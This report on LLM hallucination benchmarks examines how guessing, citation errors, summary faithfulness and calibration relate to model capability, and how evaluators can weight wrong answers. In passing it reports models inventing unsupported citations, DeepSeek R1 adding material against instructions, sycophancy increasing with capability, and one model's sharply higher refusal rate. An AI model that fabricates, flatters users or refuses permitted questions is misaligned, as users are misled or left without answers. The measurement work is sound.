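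A model also needs knowledge to search well. One FACTS question asks for the sum of the birth years of three Olympic boxers without naming any of them, so the model must first work out whom to look for. But the evidence that models with more knowledge search better is mixed. Gemini 3 Pro recalled the most facts of the 15 models that Cheng and colleagues tested and also scored highest with search. Gemini 2.5 Pro came second on recall but only 13th with search.

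### How HalluHard checks a citation

HalluHard tests long answers with citations. Of its 950 opening questions, 250 each are on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 are on programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation contains three answers. Every question comes with an instruction to cite a source for each factual claim.

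Outside programming, an automatic judge then checks the answers:

1. It extracts claims that come with a citation, and Fan and colleagues sample five per answer.
2. It searches the web for the cited source and can read the full text, including PDFs.
3. It checks that the source exists and matches the citation.
4. It checks that the source supports the claim.

A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination, and the hallucination rate is the share of checked claims that fail. In one example from Fan and colleagues, a model cited the real SimpleQA paper for the claim that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge", but the paper requires answers that don't change over time.

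For programming, the judge checks the whole response for packages, functions or arguments that don't exist, and fails the response if it finds even one. The overall score is a plain average of the four subjects, so it combines rates measured per claim with a rate measured per response.

The rules are strict. In law, a citation fails if it has the wrong year, and a claim fails if its source supports only part of it. A true statement with the wrong source also fails. Some of the best model's failures are correct statements with a bad citation, although The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes its failures as incorrect information.

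Fan and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts on about 120 claims with those of two postgraduate students. The judge agreed with the students on 97 percent of verdicts about whether a source existed and 88 percent of verdicts about whether it supported the claim. The students agreed with each other on 93 percent of the verdicts about support, only slightly more often than the judge agreed with them. However, all the claims came from the research questions, and the judge may be less accurate when the sources are court rulings rather than papers.

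### What search fixed

The table gives hallucination rates in percent for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without search.

| Subject | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medicine | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
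| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search halved Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate, almost entirely through lower rates in research and medicine. HalluHard's website, *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard*, lists Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 at about 30 percent with search, which is right for Opus 4.5 but too low for GPT-5.2.

The hallucination rate was higher with search in two cases, by 3.3 points for Opus on programming and by 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 on law. These increases are weak evidence that search can make a strong model worse. Fan and colleagues judged 600 programming responses and at most 1,500 legal claims per model, and differences of this size could easily arise by chance in such samples.

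For research questions, Fan and colleagues also report bad references and unsupported content separately. Search reduced Opus's bad references from 38.6 to 7.0 percent of claims and its unsupported content from 83.9 to 29.5 percent. The Decoder writes that unsupported content fell much less, which is true proportionally (65 percent against 82), but it fell more in percentage points (54.4 against 31.6).

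The two kinds of hallucination overlap because a claim that cites a nonexistent source is also unsupported. Subtracting these claims from the total leaves the ones that cite a real source that doesn't support them.

| Per 100 claims on research questions | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source doesn't exist or citation is wrong | 38.6 | 7.0 | 28.1 | 6.4 |
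| Real source doesn't support the claim | 45.4 | 22.6 | 47.2 | 46.2 |
| Total | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |

Search halved this second kind of failure for Opus but barely reduced it for GPT-5.2, whose improvement came almost entirely from citing papers that exist. That leaves the errors that are harder to catch, since a reader can expose an invented paper with one search but has to read a real one to find out that it doesn't contain the claim.

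Fan and colleagues suggest that the models often couldn't open PDFs from the links they found, so they cited papers they hadn't read in full. The researchers also noticed that Claude cited more encyclopedias and GPT-5.2 cited more research papers. Part of Opus's advantage may therefore come from choosing sources that are easier to read.

### Model size, reasoning and earlier mistakes

Larger models hallucinated less on HalluHard. Without search, the average hallucination rate fell from 85 percent for GPT-5-nano to 76 percent for GPT-5-mini and 72 percent for GPT-5, and it also fell from Anthropic's Haiku to Sonnet to Opus. More capable models recall more facts and papers, which helps when a model without search has to cite from memory.

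This may also explain the poor results of two Chinese open models, Kimi K2 Thinking (80 percent) and GLM-4.7 (77 percent). The Decoder notes that these models normally keep up with the top models and suspects that their developers optimized them for benchmark scores. The two models may instead have stored fewer obscure facts, since GPT-5-mini did about as badly.

Reasoning lowered the average hallucination rates of OpenAI's models on HalluHard, from 72 to 65 percent for GPT-5 and from 59 to 54 percent for GPT-5.2. DeepSeek's reasoning and ordinary modes were about level, at 77 and 76 percent. These results differ from OpenAI's on PersonQA, where o3 made more false claims than o1. One reason could be that reasoning training may make models less willing to abstain, and HalluHard gives no credit for abstaining.

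More reasoning did not consistently lower the hallucination rate. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 46 percent with no reasoning, 29 percent at low effort, 34 percent at medium and 26 percent at high. Opus 4.5's rate stayed at about 45 percent throughout, but its answers contained more claims at high effort. The number of claims available to the judge rose by 23 percent from low to high effort, even with the cap of five per answer, so a reader of the longer answers would have met more unsupported claims.

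In law, research and medicine, the hallucination rate rose from the first answer to the third. Fan and colleagues think models build on their own earlier mistakes, which remain in the conversation. They found that between 3 and 20 percent of the wrong references in a first answer came back later. GPT-5.2 without reasoning repeated 34 of 166 wrong references, and Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256.

For a model like Opus, repeated references are too rare to explain much of a rise. The follow-up questions may also be harder, because the model that plays the user has instructions to ask something specific, and specific questions tend to concern details that few documents mention. In programming, where follow-ups narrow the task to fixing one function, the hallucination rate fell. An experiment could separate the two explanations by replacing the first answer with a correct one and keeping the follow-ups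 the same.

Fan and colleagues ran a separate experiment with 350 short questions. Some were about invented things, such as the elevation of the fictional Mount Everbriar, and others were about real but obscure things, such as the dimensions of a painting in a local gallery. The models abstained more often on the invented items and hallucinated more on the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suspect that obscure items appear in the training data just enough to prompt a guess.

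The programming results show the same pattern. Without reasoning, GPT-5 invented something in 29 percent of its responses about Python and 63 percent of those about Scala, a much less common language.

### Vectara's test of summaries

In HalluHard, the model finds its own sources. Users often supply the document themselves and want a summary that adds nothing to it. Vectara, a company that sells tools for detecting and correcting hallucinations, has ranked models on this task since 2023.

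The model receives an article and must summarize it in at most a fifth of its length, using only the information in the text. Vectara's detector, HHEM, then scores the summary from 0 to 1. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5. This rate excludes refusals, so Vectara also publishes the share of articles each model summarized.

By late 2025 the leading models had similar scores, and Vectara replaced its 1,000 articles with more than 7,700 new ones. Hallucination rates rose sharply on the new articles, which are up to 32,000 tokens long and include legal, medical and technical texts.

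Some of that rise would occur even if each statement were as likely to be supported as before, because longer articles allow longer summaries, which have more chances to include an unsupported statement. Rates from the old and new sets therefore aren't comparable.

The order of the models surprised Vectara. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, ranked first with a hallucination rate of 3.3 percent. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 13.6 percent, which put it outside the top 25. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, all of which reason before answering, had rates above 10 percent.

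Results on the old articles were similar. Vectara's *DeepSeek R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek V3* reports a hallucination rate of 14.3 percent for R1, far above that of V3, which isn't a reasoning model. Vectara's *Why does DeepSeek R1 hallucinate so much* proposes that R1 is "overhelping", adding information that seems relevant even when told to keep to the text. Some of these additions are true and might be useful to a reader, but they still break the instruction. In a summary of a contract, even a true addition could mislead someone about what the parties agreed.

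Results from a different judge weaken the case against reasoning models. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues) describes limitations in current hallucination detectors and introduces FaithJudge, a language model that is given human-annotated examples before it judges a response. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means fetching documents and having the model answer from them.) The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* lists hallucination rates of 6.7 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 9.8 percent for a later version of R1, both reasoning models, compared with 15.9 percent for GPT-4o and 16.4 percent for Llama 3.3 70B, which don't reason at length. The judge, tasks and models all differ from those of Vectara's main leaderboard, so the two results don't contradict each other, but neither is enough to conclude that reasoning models in general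 summarize less faithfully.

Vectara also has something to gain from high hallucination rates, since its announcement of the new leaderboard ends by offering readers HHEM and a tool that corrects hallucinations. That interest gives it no obvious reason to favour one developer's models, so the ranking is less suspect than the overall level of the rates. The articles are private, which prevents developers from training on them but also prevents outsiders from checking HHEM's results.

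### The four parts of FACTS

Google DeepMind's FACTS suite combines grounded and closed-book tests. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) explains that Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, runs the tests and keeps part of the questions private. The suite has four parts:

- **Grounding:** the model answers a request about a document of up to 32,000 tokens. One unsupported claim fails the whole response, and so does an answer too vague to be useful.
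- **Multimodal:** the model answers a question about an image. The response must include the essential facts and contradict none.
- **Parametric:** the model answers 2,104 short factual questions without tools. Cheng and colleagues kept only questions that five open models had all failed.
- **Search:** the model answers 1,884 questions that are hard to answer from memory, and all models use the same search engine.

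The FACTS Score is the average of the four. The table gives the results of five of the 15 models.

| Model | FACTS Score | Grounding | Multimodal | Parametric | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 69.0 | 46.1 | 76.4 | 83.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1 | 74.2 | 46.9 | 63.2 | 63.9 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 69.6 | 44.1 | 55.8 | 77.7 |
| o3 | 52.0 | 36.2 | 39.9 | 57.1 | 74.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.3 | 62.1 | 39.2 | 30.6 | 73.2 |

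Gemini 3 Pro came first by almost seven points. In its announcement, Google DeepMind highlights that the model made 55 percent fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on Search and 35 percent fewer on Parametric. It doesn't comment on Grounding, where Gemini 3 Pro scored five points lower than its predecessor, a drop larger than the margins of error. The newer model was more accurate when answering from memory or with search, but it kept less closely to documents it was given, which is consistent with its weak result on Vectara's leaderboard.

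Google built the FACTS suite, and Google's models took the top two places. Cheng and colleagues dropped Search questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer from memory, which worked against Google's models. On Parametric, however, Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the reference answers and also graded the responses. Gemini 3 Pro's lead on recall is still probably real, because human annotators checked every reference answer and the model also led on accuracy in AA-Omniscience in November 2025.

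The Grounding scores are less certain because the judges make many mistakes. Cheng and colleagues tested them on 320 human-rated responses. Based on the published precision and recall, GPT-5 caught about 68 percent of the ungrounded responses and wrongly rejected 27 percent of the grounded ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 49 percent and wrongly rejected 17 percent. If those error rates held for every model, a model whose responses were all grounded would score about 78, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's 74 could be much closer to the highest achievable score than it appears.

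The FACTS Score also rewards guessing, because it averages accuracy. On Parametric, as on SimpleQA, o4-mini scored higher than GPT-5 mini despite giving far more wrong answers. On Parametric, o4-mini got 20 percent right and about 69 percent wrong, while GPT-5 mini got 16 percent right and 16 percent wrong. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the problem and publish abstention rates alongside accuracy.

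### One trait or several

Those abstention rates let us calculate a hallucination rate for two parts of FACTS using Artificial Analysis' denominator. The table compares the results with AA-Omniscience, FACTS Grounding (where higher is better) and HalluHard without search.

| Model | AA-Omniscience | FACTS Parametric | FACTS Search | FACTS Grounding | HalluHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 94% | 73% | 69 | 62% |
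| GPT-5 | 81% | 70% | 59% | 70 | 65% |
| Grok 4 | 64% | 81% | 78% | 55 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 80% | 37% | 62 | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48% | 56% | 26% | 62 | 66% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 48% | 55% | 23% | 55 | – |

The two closed-book tests give roughly the same ranking, with Gemini 3 Pro at the top and Sonnet 4.5 and Claude 4.1 Opus at the bottom. Models still guess when they can use a search engine. When Gemini 3 Pro failed to find the right answer with search, it gave a wrong one 73 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for Claude 4.1 Opus.

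A rank correlation of 1 means two tests put the models in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. Across all 15 models in FACTS, the rank correlation between Parametric and Search is about 0.69 for hallucination rate but only about 0.23 for accuracy. A closed-book test is therefore better at predicting whether a model will guess when its search fails than how often its search will succeed.

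A closed-book hallucination rate is still informative when a model can search, but it is less important because the model has fewer questions left to guess at. Gemini 3 Pro gave about 12 wrong answers per 100 Search questions, compared with about 8 for Claude 4.1 Opus, but it also gave 19 more correct answers than Claude.

Faithfulness to a document seems to be separate from the tendency to guess on Parametric. Across the 15 models, the Parametric hallucination rate has almost no correlation with the Grounding score (about −0.05), whereas a shared tendency to make things up should produce a clearly negative one. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 guessed almost equally often on Parametric, but Gemini had the highest Grounding score and o3 had the second lowest.

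With only 15 models, several of them from the same families, the true correlation could still be moderate, and the judges' mistakes would make it look weaker than it is. But there is also reason to expect two separate traits, because saying that a fact is missing is a different task from answering only from a document and leaving out what was learned elsewhere. Fan and colleagues argue that tests with a document partly measure how well a model follows instructions.

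HalluHard measures something different from AA-Omniscience. The four models in the table with HalluHard results have hallucination rates ranging from 48 to 88 percent on AA-Omniscience but only from 60 to 66 percent on HalluHard. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate of any model when AA-Omniscience launched, but the third-highest of 17 configurations on HalluHard, at nearly 80 percent. Models are told to admit what they don't know on AA-Omniscience, whereas on HalluHard they are told to cite sources, and abstentions are left out of the rate. Haiku's caution therefore didn't improve its HalluHard result, and its limited knowledge made the result much worse.

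"Hallucination" therefore covers at least two tendencies: guessing when a fact is missing and adding to a supplied text. Scores on some tests also depend on how much the model knows. Among these models, Gemini 3 Pro was one of the worst for guessing, middling to good at not adding to a supplied text, depending on the judge, and the best for knowledge.

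## Whether general capability predicts factual reliability across models

Gemini 3 Pro combined wide knowledge with a strong tendency to guess, but finding out how the two are usually related requires comparing many models.

Greater capability can make a model more reliable, because a model that knows more has fewer gaps to fill with guesses. GPT-5.5, for example, gave fewer wrong answers than GPT-5, although its hallucination rate was higher. A capable model may also work out that a question has no answer.

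The opposing view is that knowing when to abstain is separate from general capability, and that developers can train or neglect it at any capability level. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, gave about half as many wrong answers as Gemini 3 Pro while recalling about as many facts. A capability index would barely measure this trait, since hardly any of its component tests reward abstaining when unsure.

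The evidence favours the first view for accuracy and the second for abstention. Calibration lies somewhere in between.

### Model size and recall of facts

*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) covers 16 open models from four families, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned). Recall improved by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in size. Size accounted for 79 percent of the variation in recall between models (a correlation of 0.89). Llama models did better than the trend, and Gemma and Qwen models did worse, so data or training matters too.

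*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested an even wider range of models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and found that accuracy rose 15.9 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size. Letting the models reason first added only about 2 points. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) found a weaker correlation between size and correctness, from 0.45 to 0.71 depending on the questions.

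Three research teams thus found the same trend using different questions, which is good evidence that larger models know more. This is less certain for the leading commercial models, because their developers don't publish parameter counts. A correlation that relies on estimated sizes can be fragile. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, found a rank correlation of 0.68 between size and scores from human graders across 17 models. After the researchers removed three proprietary models whose sizes they had estimated, no correlation with size was statistically significant.

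Accuracy can also understate what a model knows, as it did for GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 21.5 points lower than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The paper attributes the lower score to refusals rather than lost knowledge. On one tier of questions, Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

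### Correlations with the Intelligence Index

Jackson and colleagues plotted the net scores of their 36 models against the Intelligence Index of November 2025, which didn't yet include AA-Omniscience. They conclude that overall intelligence doesn't reliably predict knowledge or a low hallucination rate. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b scored well on the index but guessed so often that their net scores were poor. Llama 3.1 405B, an older, very large model, had a better net score than Kimi K2 Thinking and Grok 4 Fast, though both are more capable overall.

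The correlation could still be fairly strong despite a few exceptions, and the paper gives no coefficient. It does report that models that cost more to run tended to have higher net scores, which supports the first view.

The comparison with size is more informative because it separates accuracy from hallucination rate. Among open models, accuracy clearly rose with size, but hallucination rates didn't consistently fall. NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B V2 had a higher net score than other models of similar or larger size.

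Artificial Analysis continues to plot these comparisons without coefficients, but published figures allow a rough calculation for six models with scores on version 4.0 of the index: Grok 4, Grok 4.20, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. According to VentureBeat, accuracy and hallucination rate each made up 6.25 percent of that version. The last column of the table removes both from the index before comparing. (Some of the Grok figures are estimates from other published numbers.)

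| Rank correlation with capability, six models | Index as published | Index without AA-Omniscience |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Hallucination rate | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Net score | 0.47 | 0.38 |

In this group, models with higher index scores tended to be more accurate, but the index score barely predicted how readily a model guessed. The sample is very small, and the two Grok models aren't independent of each other, nor are the two Gemini models. With six models, a rank correlation is statistically significant at the 5 percent level only above about 0.88, so only the 0.90 passes, and barely. For five models on version 4.1.1 (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1), the correlations fall in the same order, with 0.62 for accuracy, 0.29 for net score and 0.10 for hallucination rate.

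Net score falls in the middle because it includes accuracy. If a model's hallucination rate stays at 50 percent while its accuracy rises from 40 to 60 percent, it gives 20 wrong answers per 100 questions instead of 30, and its net score rises from 10 to 40. Yet it still guesses as often as before when it lacks an answer. A correlation between capability and net score is therefore poor evidence that more capable models are better at abstaining.

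The index also correlates with the hallucination measure partly because it includes it. Let w be the weight of non-hallucination, s the standard deviation of models' non-hallucination scores, and r the standard deviation of their scores on everything else. If the two were completely unrelated, the correlation between index and non-hallucination would still be

w × s / √((1 − w)² × r² + w² × s²).

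The formula gives 0.13 with Artificial Analysis' current weight of 5 percent, s at 25 points and r at 10. It gives 0.31 with r at 4, for leading models that differ less on everything else. Anyone who calculates a correlation from the current index should first remove AA-Omniscience from it.

### A common factor behind benchmark scores

Accuracy probably rises with the index because scores on most benchmarks rise together. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and still 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

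Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to such scores. The method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second that captures the most of what remains. The first component captured about half of the variation, and all its listed weights were positive, so it amounts to a measure of general capability. The second was only borderline distinguishable from noise. Models that scored high on it were good at operating computers and weak at vision and advanced mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all Claude models.

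A strong first component could arise because models have one underlying ability that improves everything at once, or because developers work on every ability separately to meet customer demand. If the first explanation is right, abstention might improve along with coding, but under the second it would improve only in models whose developers worked on it. Epoch AI regards Claudiness as weak evidence for the second explanation, since Anthropic's focus on agents and coding didn't make its models exceptional at mathematics.

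None of the 12 benchmarks with the largest weights in the first component is a hallucination test. The analysis is good evidence that mathematics, coding and science scores correlate, but little evidence about abstention. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, analyses 39 models and 14 benchmarks in a similar way. He points out that in psychology, general intelligence refers to how abilities correlate, not just to how many there are. Leading on all 14 benchmarks would not necessarily predict whether a model admits ignorance.

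Researchers also disagree about how many factors there are. The *ADELE technical blog* cites a 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues that found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and a study by Ilić that found only one. It attributes such conflicts partly to the choice of tests, which may not cover all the relevant abilities.

### How the choice of models and questions distorts a correlation

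A narrow range of models weakens a correlation. If r is the correlation across all models and a smaller group varies only u times as much in capability, the correlation in that group should be about

r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²).

With r at 0.8 and u at 0.3, this gives 0.37. The five models on version 4.1.1 had index scores between 61 and 66, so their scores' weaker correlation with accuracy doesn't mean that knowledge has stopped rising with capability. A very wide range strengthens the correlation. Epoch AI cautions that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so a sample running from 2019 to 2025 will make most benchmarks look closely related.

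Counting several settings of one model as separate models makes a correlation look more certain than it is. For example, two of the three highest accuracy scores on AA-Omniscience v1.1 belong to Claude Fable 5.1 at different effort levels. A Pearson correlation of 0.6 is statistically significant with 15 independent models. If the 15 results come from 5 models at three settings each, the evidence is closer to that from 5 independent models, and the correlation would need to reach 0.88 to be significant. Epoch AI avoids this problem in its component analysis by keeping only each model's best score across settings.

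Wrong reference answers raise the hallucination rate more for models that know more. Suppose a model knows the answers to 90 of 100 questions, guesses wrongly on 5 and abstains on 5. Its hallucination rate should be 50 percent. If the reference answers to 3 of the questions it knows are wrong, the grader counts 8 incorrect answers and 5 abstentions, and the rate rises to 62 percent. A model that knows only 30 answers, and guesses wrongly on half of the rest, would have about one correct answer marked wrong, and its rate would rise only from 50 to 51 percent. Wrong reference answers can therefore make more knowledgeable models look more prone to guessing.

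The share of invalid benchmark questions is hard to estimate. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives invalid-question rates for nine benchmarks, from 2 percent for the mathematics part of MMLU to 42 percent for GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems. But the chart's axis is labelled "Precision@50", which usually means the share of real faults among the 50 most suspicious items. If that is the meaning here, the rate across all of GSM8K could be much lower.

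### Abstention differs between developers

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* describes the hallucination rate as a "vendor fingerprint". When Google's smaller Gemma models didn't know the answer to one of the paper's hardest questions, they invented one 89 to 97 percent of the time, compared with 3 to 28 percent for Anthropic's Claude models. A sample of small Gemma models and large Claude models would show hallucination falling steeply with size, even if size had no effect.

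Gemma and Llama were similar in size in *KGHaluBench*, so size can't explain why Gemma hallucinated about twice as often. *PhantomBench* (2026) measured how often six models described things that don't exist and found an even wider spread. Gemma 3 described them in 73.3 percent of cases and Llama 3.1 8B in 7.3 percent. The more cautious models also tended to decline more often when asked about things that do exist, so part of their advantage came from declining more in general, not from recognizing what was invented.

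Capability helps more when a model can work out by reasoning that it should refuse. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on impossible programming requests. Some were impossible in theory, and others named software packages that don't exist. On the theoretically impossible requests, the smallest models hallucinated on 84 percent of prompts and the largest on 32 percent, and the rank correlation between model size and hallucination rate was −0.71. For two kinds of invented packages, the correlation was only −0.43 and not statistically significant, and the largest models still hallucinated on 85 percent of prompts.

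A model can work out that a task is impossible, just as it can count the letters in a word, but it can't deduce whether someone has published a package with a particular name. It has to recall that, as it would a birthday. The study's cleanest comparison is between OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. Both had an overall hallucination rate of 46 percent.

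In tests with images, *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) also found that stronger general performance didn't necessarily reduce hallucination, so it recommends training specifically for refusal. Hallucination rates on unanswerable prompts were often close to 100 percent across model families.

These studies suggest that more capable models are better at abstaining when the question itself contains a clue that they should. When a model doesn't know a fact, the developer's training choices seem to matter more than capability. Larger models hallucinated less on HalluHard, but that test gives no credit for abstaining and depends heavily on knowledge.

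### Safetywashing and two measures of calibration

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest attempt to correlate safety measures with capability. Its models are now old, but its method is still useful. The paper examines whether safety benchmarks measure anything that general progress wouldn't improve anyway. Its title refers to presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety.

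1. They collected scores from 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
2. They took the first principal component of those scores, which captured 71 percent of the variation, as each model's capability score.
3. They calculated the rank correlation between that score and each safety benchmark, arranged so that a higher score always meant safer behaviour.

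For comparison, Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of 81.5 percent between the mathematics sections of two American college entrance exams, the SAT and the ACT. TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, had a correlation of 81.2 percent with capability. They conclude that the multiple-choice version they used is close to being another accuracy test. Resistance to sycophancy, the habit of repeating an answer that the user prefers, had a correlation of −66.8 percent with capability, meaning that more capable models tended to go along with the user more often.

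Ren and colleagues compared calibration with accuracy on MMLU instead of the capability score, and the result depended on how they measured calibration. Calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1 percent with accuracy, while the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5 percent. The Brier score is the average of (q − c)², where q is the stated confidence and c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

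For example, model A might be right 60 percent of the time and always state 60 percent confidence, while model B is right 90 percent of the time and always claims to be certain.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 90% |
| Stated confidence | 60% | 100% |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.10 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.24 | 0.10 |

A is perfectly calibrated and B is overconfident, yet B has the much better Brier score because it makes fewer mistakes. The Brier score works well for comparing two training methods on one model, as Ren and colleagues note, but it is misleading across models with different accuracy. A low correlation with general capability means only that general progress hasn't improved a measure automatically, not that the measure is good.

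### The reliability of AI agents

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton study, measured reliability separately from accuracy in 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models worked as agents, using tools to carry out tasks in several steps. The tasks came from GAIA, with 165 research and file-handling problems, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service. Each agent attempted every task five times.

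Their measure of consistency is (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks, where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. Two agents that both succeed 60 percent of the time can score very differently. An agent that always solves the same 60 of 100 tasks and always fails the other 40 scores 1, while an agent that succeeds on three of five attempts at every task scores 0.04. The first is much easier to use safely, because its owner can find out which tasks not to give it.

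Rabanser and colleagues use this kind of case to answer the objection that reliability is redundant with capability. They agree that a perfect agent would be perfectly consistent, but current agents are far from perfect, and two agents with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways.

Their overall reliability score, which averages consistency, predictability and robustness, improved only a little over the two years, moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The formula may partly explain this, since an agent that fails every attempt also scores 1 for consistency.

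Their predictability score is 1 minus the Brier score, so by Ren and colleagues' argument it should rise with accuracy even if calibration doesn't improve. That makes the small overall gain more striking, because rising accuracy should have lifted the score by itself. Rabanser and colleagues also report two separate measures that are more informative:

- **Calibration** improved noticeably in recent models, particularly in Claude models.
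- **Discrimination**, which is how often an agent is more confident about a task it solved than about one it failed, generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse.

An agent that states 70 percent confidence on every task and succeeds on 70 percent of them is perfectly calibrated, but it can't tell which tasks it will fail. It needs that ability, called discrimination, to abstain on the right ones. Better calibration in newer models is therefore only a partial advance. It may reflect deliberate training as much as general capability, though Rabanser and colleagues can't confirm this from outside the AI companies.

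Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 τ-bench airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Calibration improved on the cleaned set because a wrong answer key makes a confident, correct agent look overconfident. The ranking of individual models is still uncertain, because 26 tasks is a small sample and they ran each benchmark with a single software setup.

On those 26 tasks, most models' confidence was no better than chance at separating successes from failures, so having them abstain when their confidence was low would not have made their remaining answers more accurate. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did modestly better than chance, and GPT-5.5 did not.

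## How evaluators can weigh factuality against reasoning

A model's capability score is a poor predictor of how readily it guesses, so an evaluator who ranks models on both has to decide how heavily to penalize false answers. The penalty should depend on how much harm a false answer would do to the person who receives it.

Let a correct answer be worth 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. A model's value per 100 questions is then

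value = correct − L × incorrect.

L has the same place in the formula as the wrong-answer penalty k, but a test's designers choose k, whereas L depends on the user's situation. A net score therefore ranks models correctly only for users whose L is close to the test's k.

### The cost at which the better model changes

The table gives the value of four models at several levels of L. The figures for GPT-5 at high effort (39 right, about 49 wrong) and Claude 4.5 Haiku (16 right, about 22 wrong) come from the November 2025 results of Jackson and colleagues. Artificial Analysis tested the two newer models, Claude Fable 5.1 (68 right, 22 wrong) and Gemini 4 Carbon (about 59 right, 5 wrong), on version 1.1. The older and newer pairs were tested on different editions, so only comparisons within a pair are fair.

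| Cost of a wrong answer (L) | GPT-5 (high) | Claude 4.5 Haiku | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39 | 16 | 68 | 59 |
| 0.5 | 14 | 5 | 57 | 56 |
| 1 | −10 | −6 | 46 | 54 |
| 3 | −109 | −50 | 2 | 45 |
| 10 | −455 | −202 | −152 | 13 |

GPT-5 and Haiku draw level when 39 − 49.4L = 16 − 21.8L, which makes L about 0.83. (With the 28 percent hallucination rate that the launch announcement also gives for Haiku, it would be 0.89.)

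By then both models have negative value. Haiku's value drops below zero at an L of about 0.73 and GPT-5's at 0.79, so a user for whom Haiku was the better of the two would have done better to use neither. Haiku was never the best choice among the four models in the earlier launch table. Grok 4 was best up to an L of about 0.36, and Claude 4.1 Opus from there to about 1.2. Above that, none of the four was worth using for hard questions without checking the answers.

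Fable 5.1 and Carbon score equally when L is about 0.54, though rounding in the published figures means the crossover could be anywhere from 0.48 to 0.60. Both scores are far above zero at that point. Fable 5.1 remains useful until L reaches about 3, and Carbon until about 13. The choice of L therefore matters more in practice than it did in 2025, because it now determines which of two models worth using scores higher.

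All of this assumes that a model answers the same way whatever the penalty for a mistake. But the AA-Omniscience prompt doesn't state the penalty, and stating one changed how models answered SimpleQA. Fable 5.1 might abstain more if the prompt stated a high penalty, and Carbon might guess more, and get some of the guesses right, with a stated penalty of zero. So the table probably exaggerates the gap between them at both high and zero penalties. An evaluator could check this by running the test at two or three stated penalties and publishing a row for each.

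### The cost of checking and of needless abstention

Many users can check an answer before relying on it. Suppose that each check costs h, that the user checks everything the model answers, and that checking catches every error. The value becomes

correct − h × (correct + incorrect).

Checking a model's answers is worthwhile when h is less than L times the model's error rate on the questions it attempts. That rate is about 56 percent for GPT-5, 24 percent for Fable 5.1 and 7 percent for Carbon. If a check costs a fifth of what a right answer is worth (h = 0.2), checking is worthwhile once L exceeds 0.36 for GPT-5, 0.82 for Fable 5.1 and 2.8 for Carbon.

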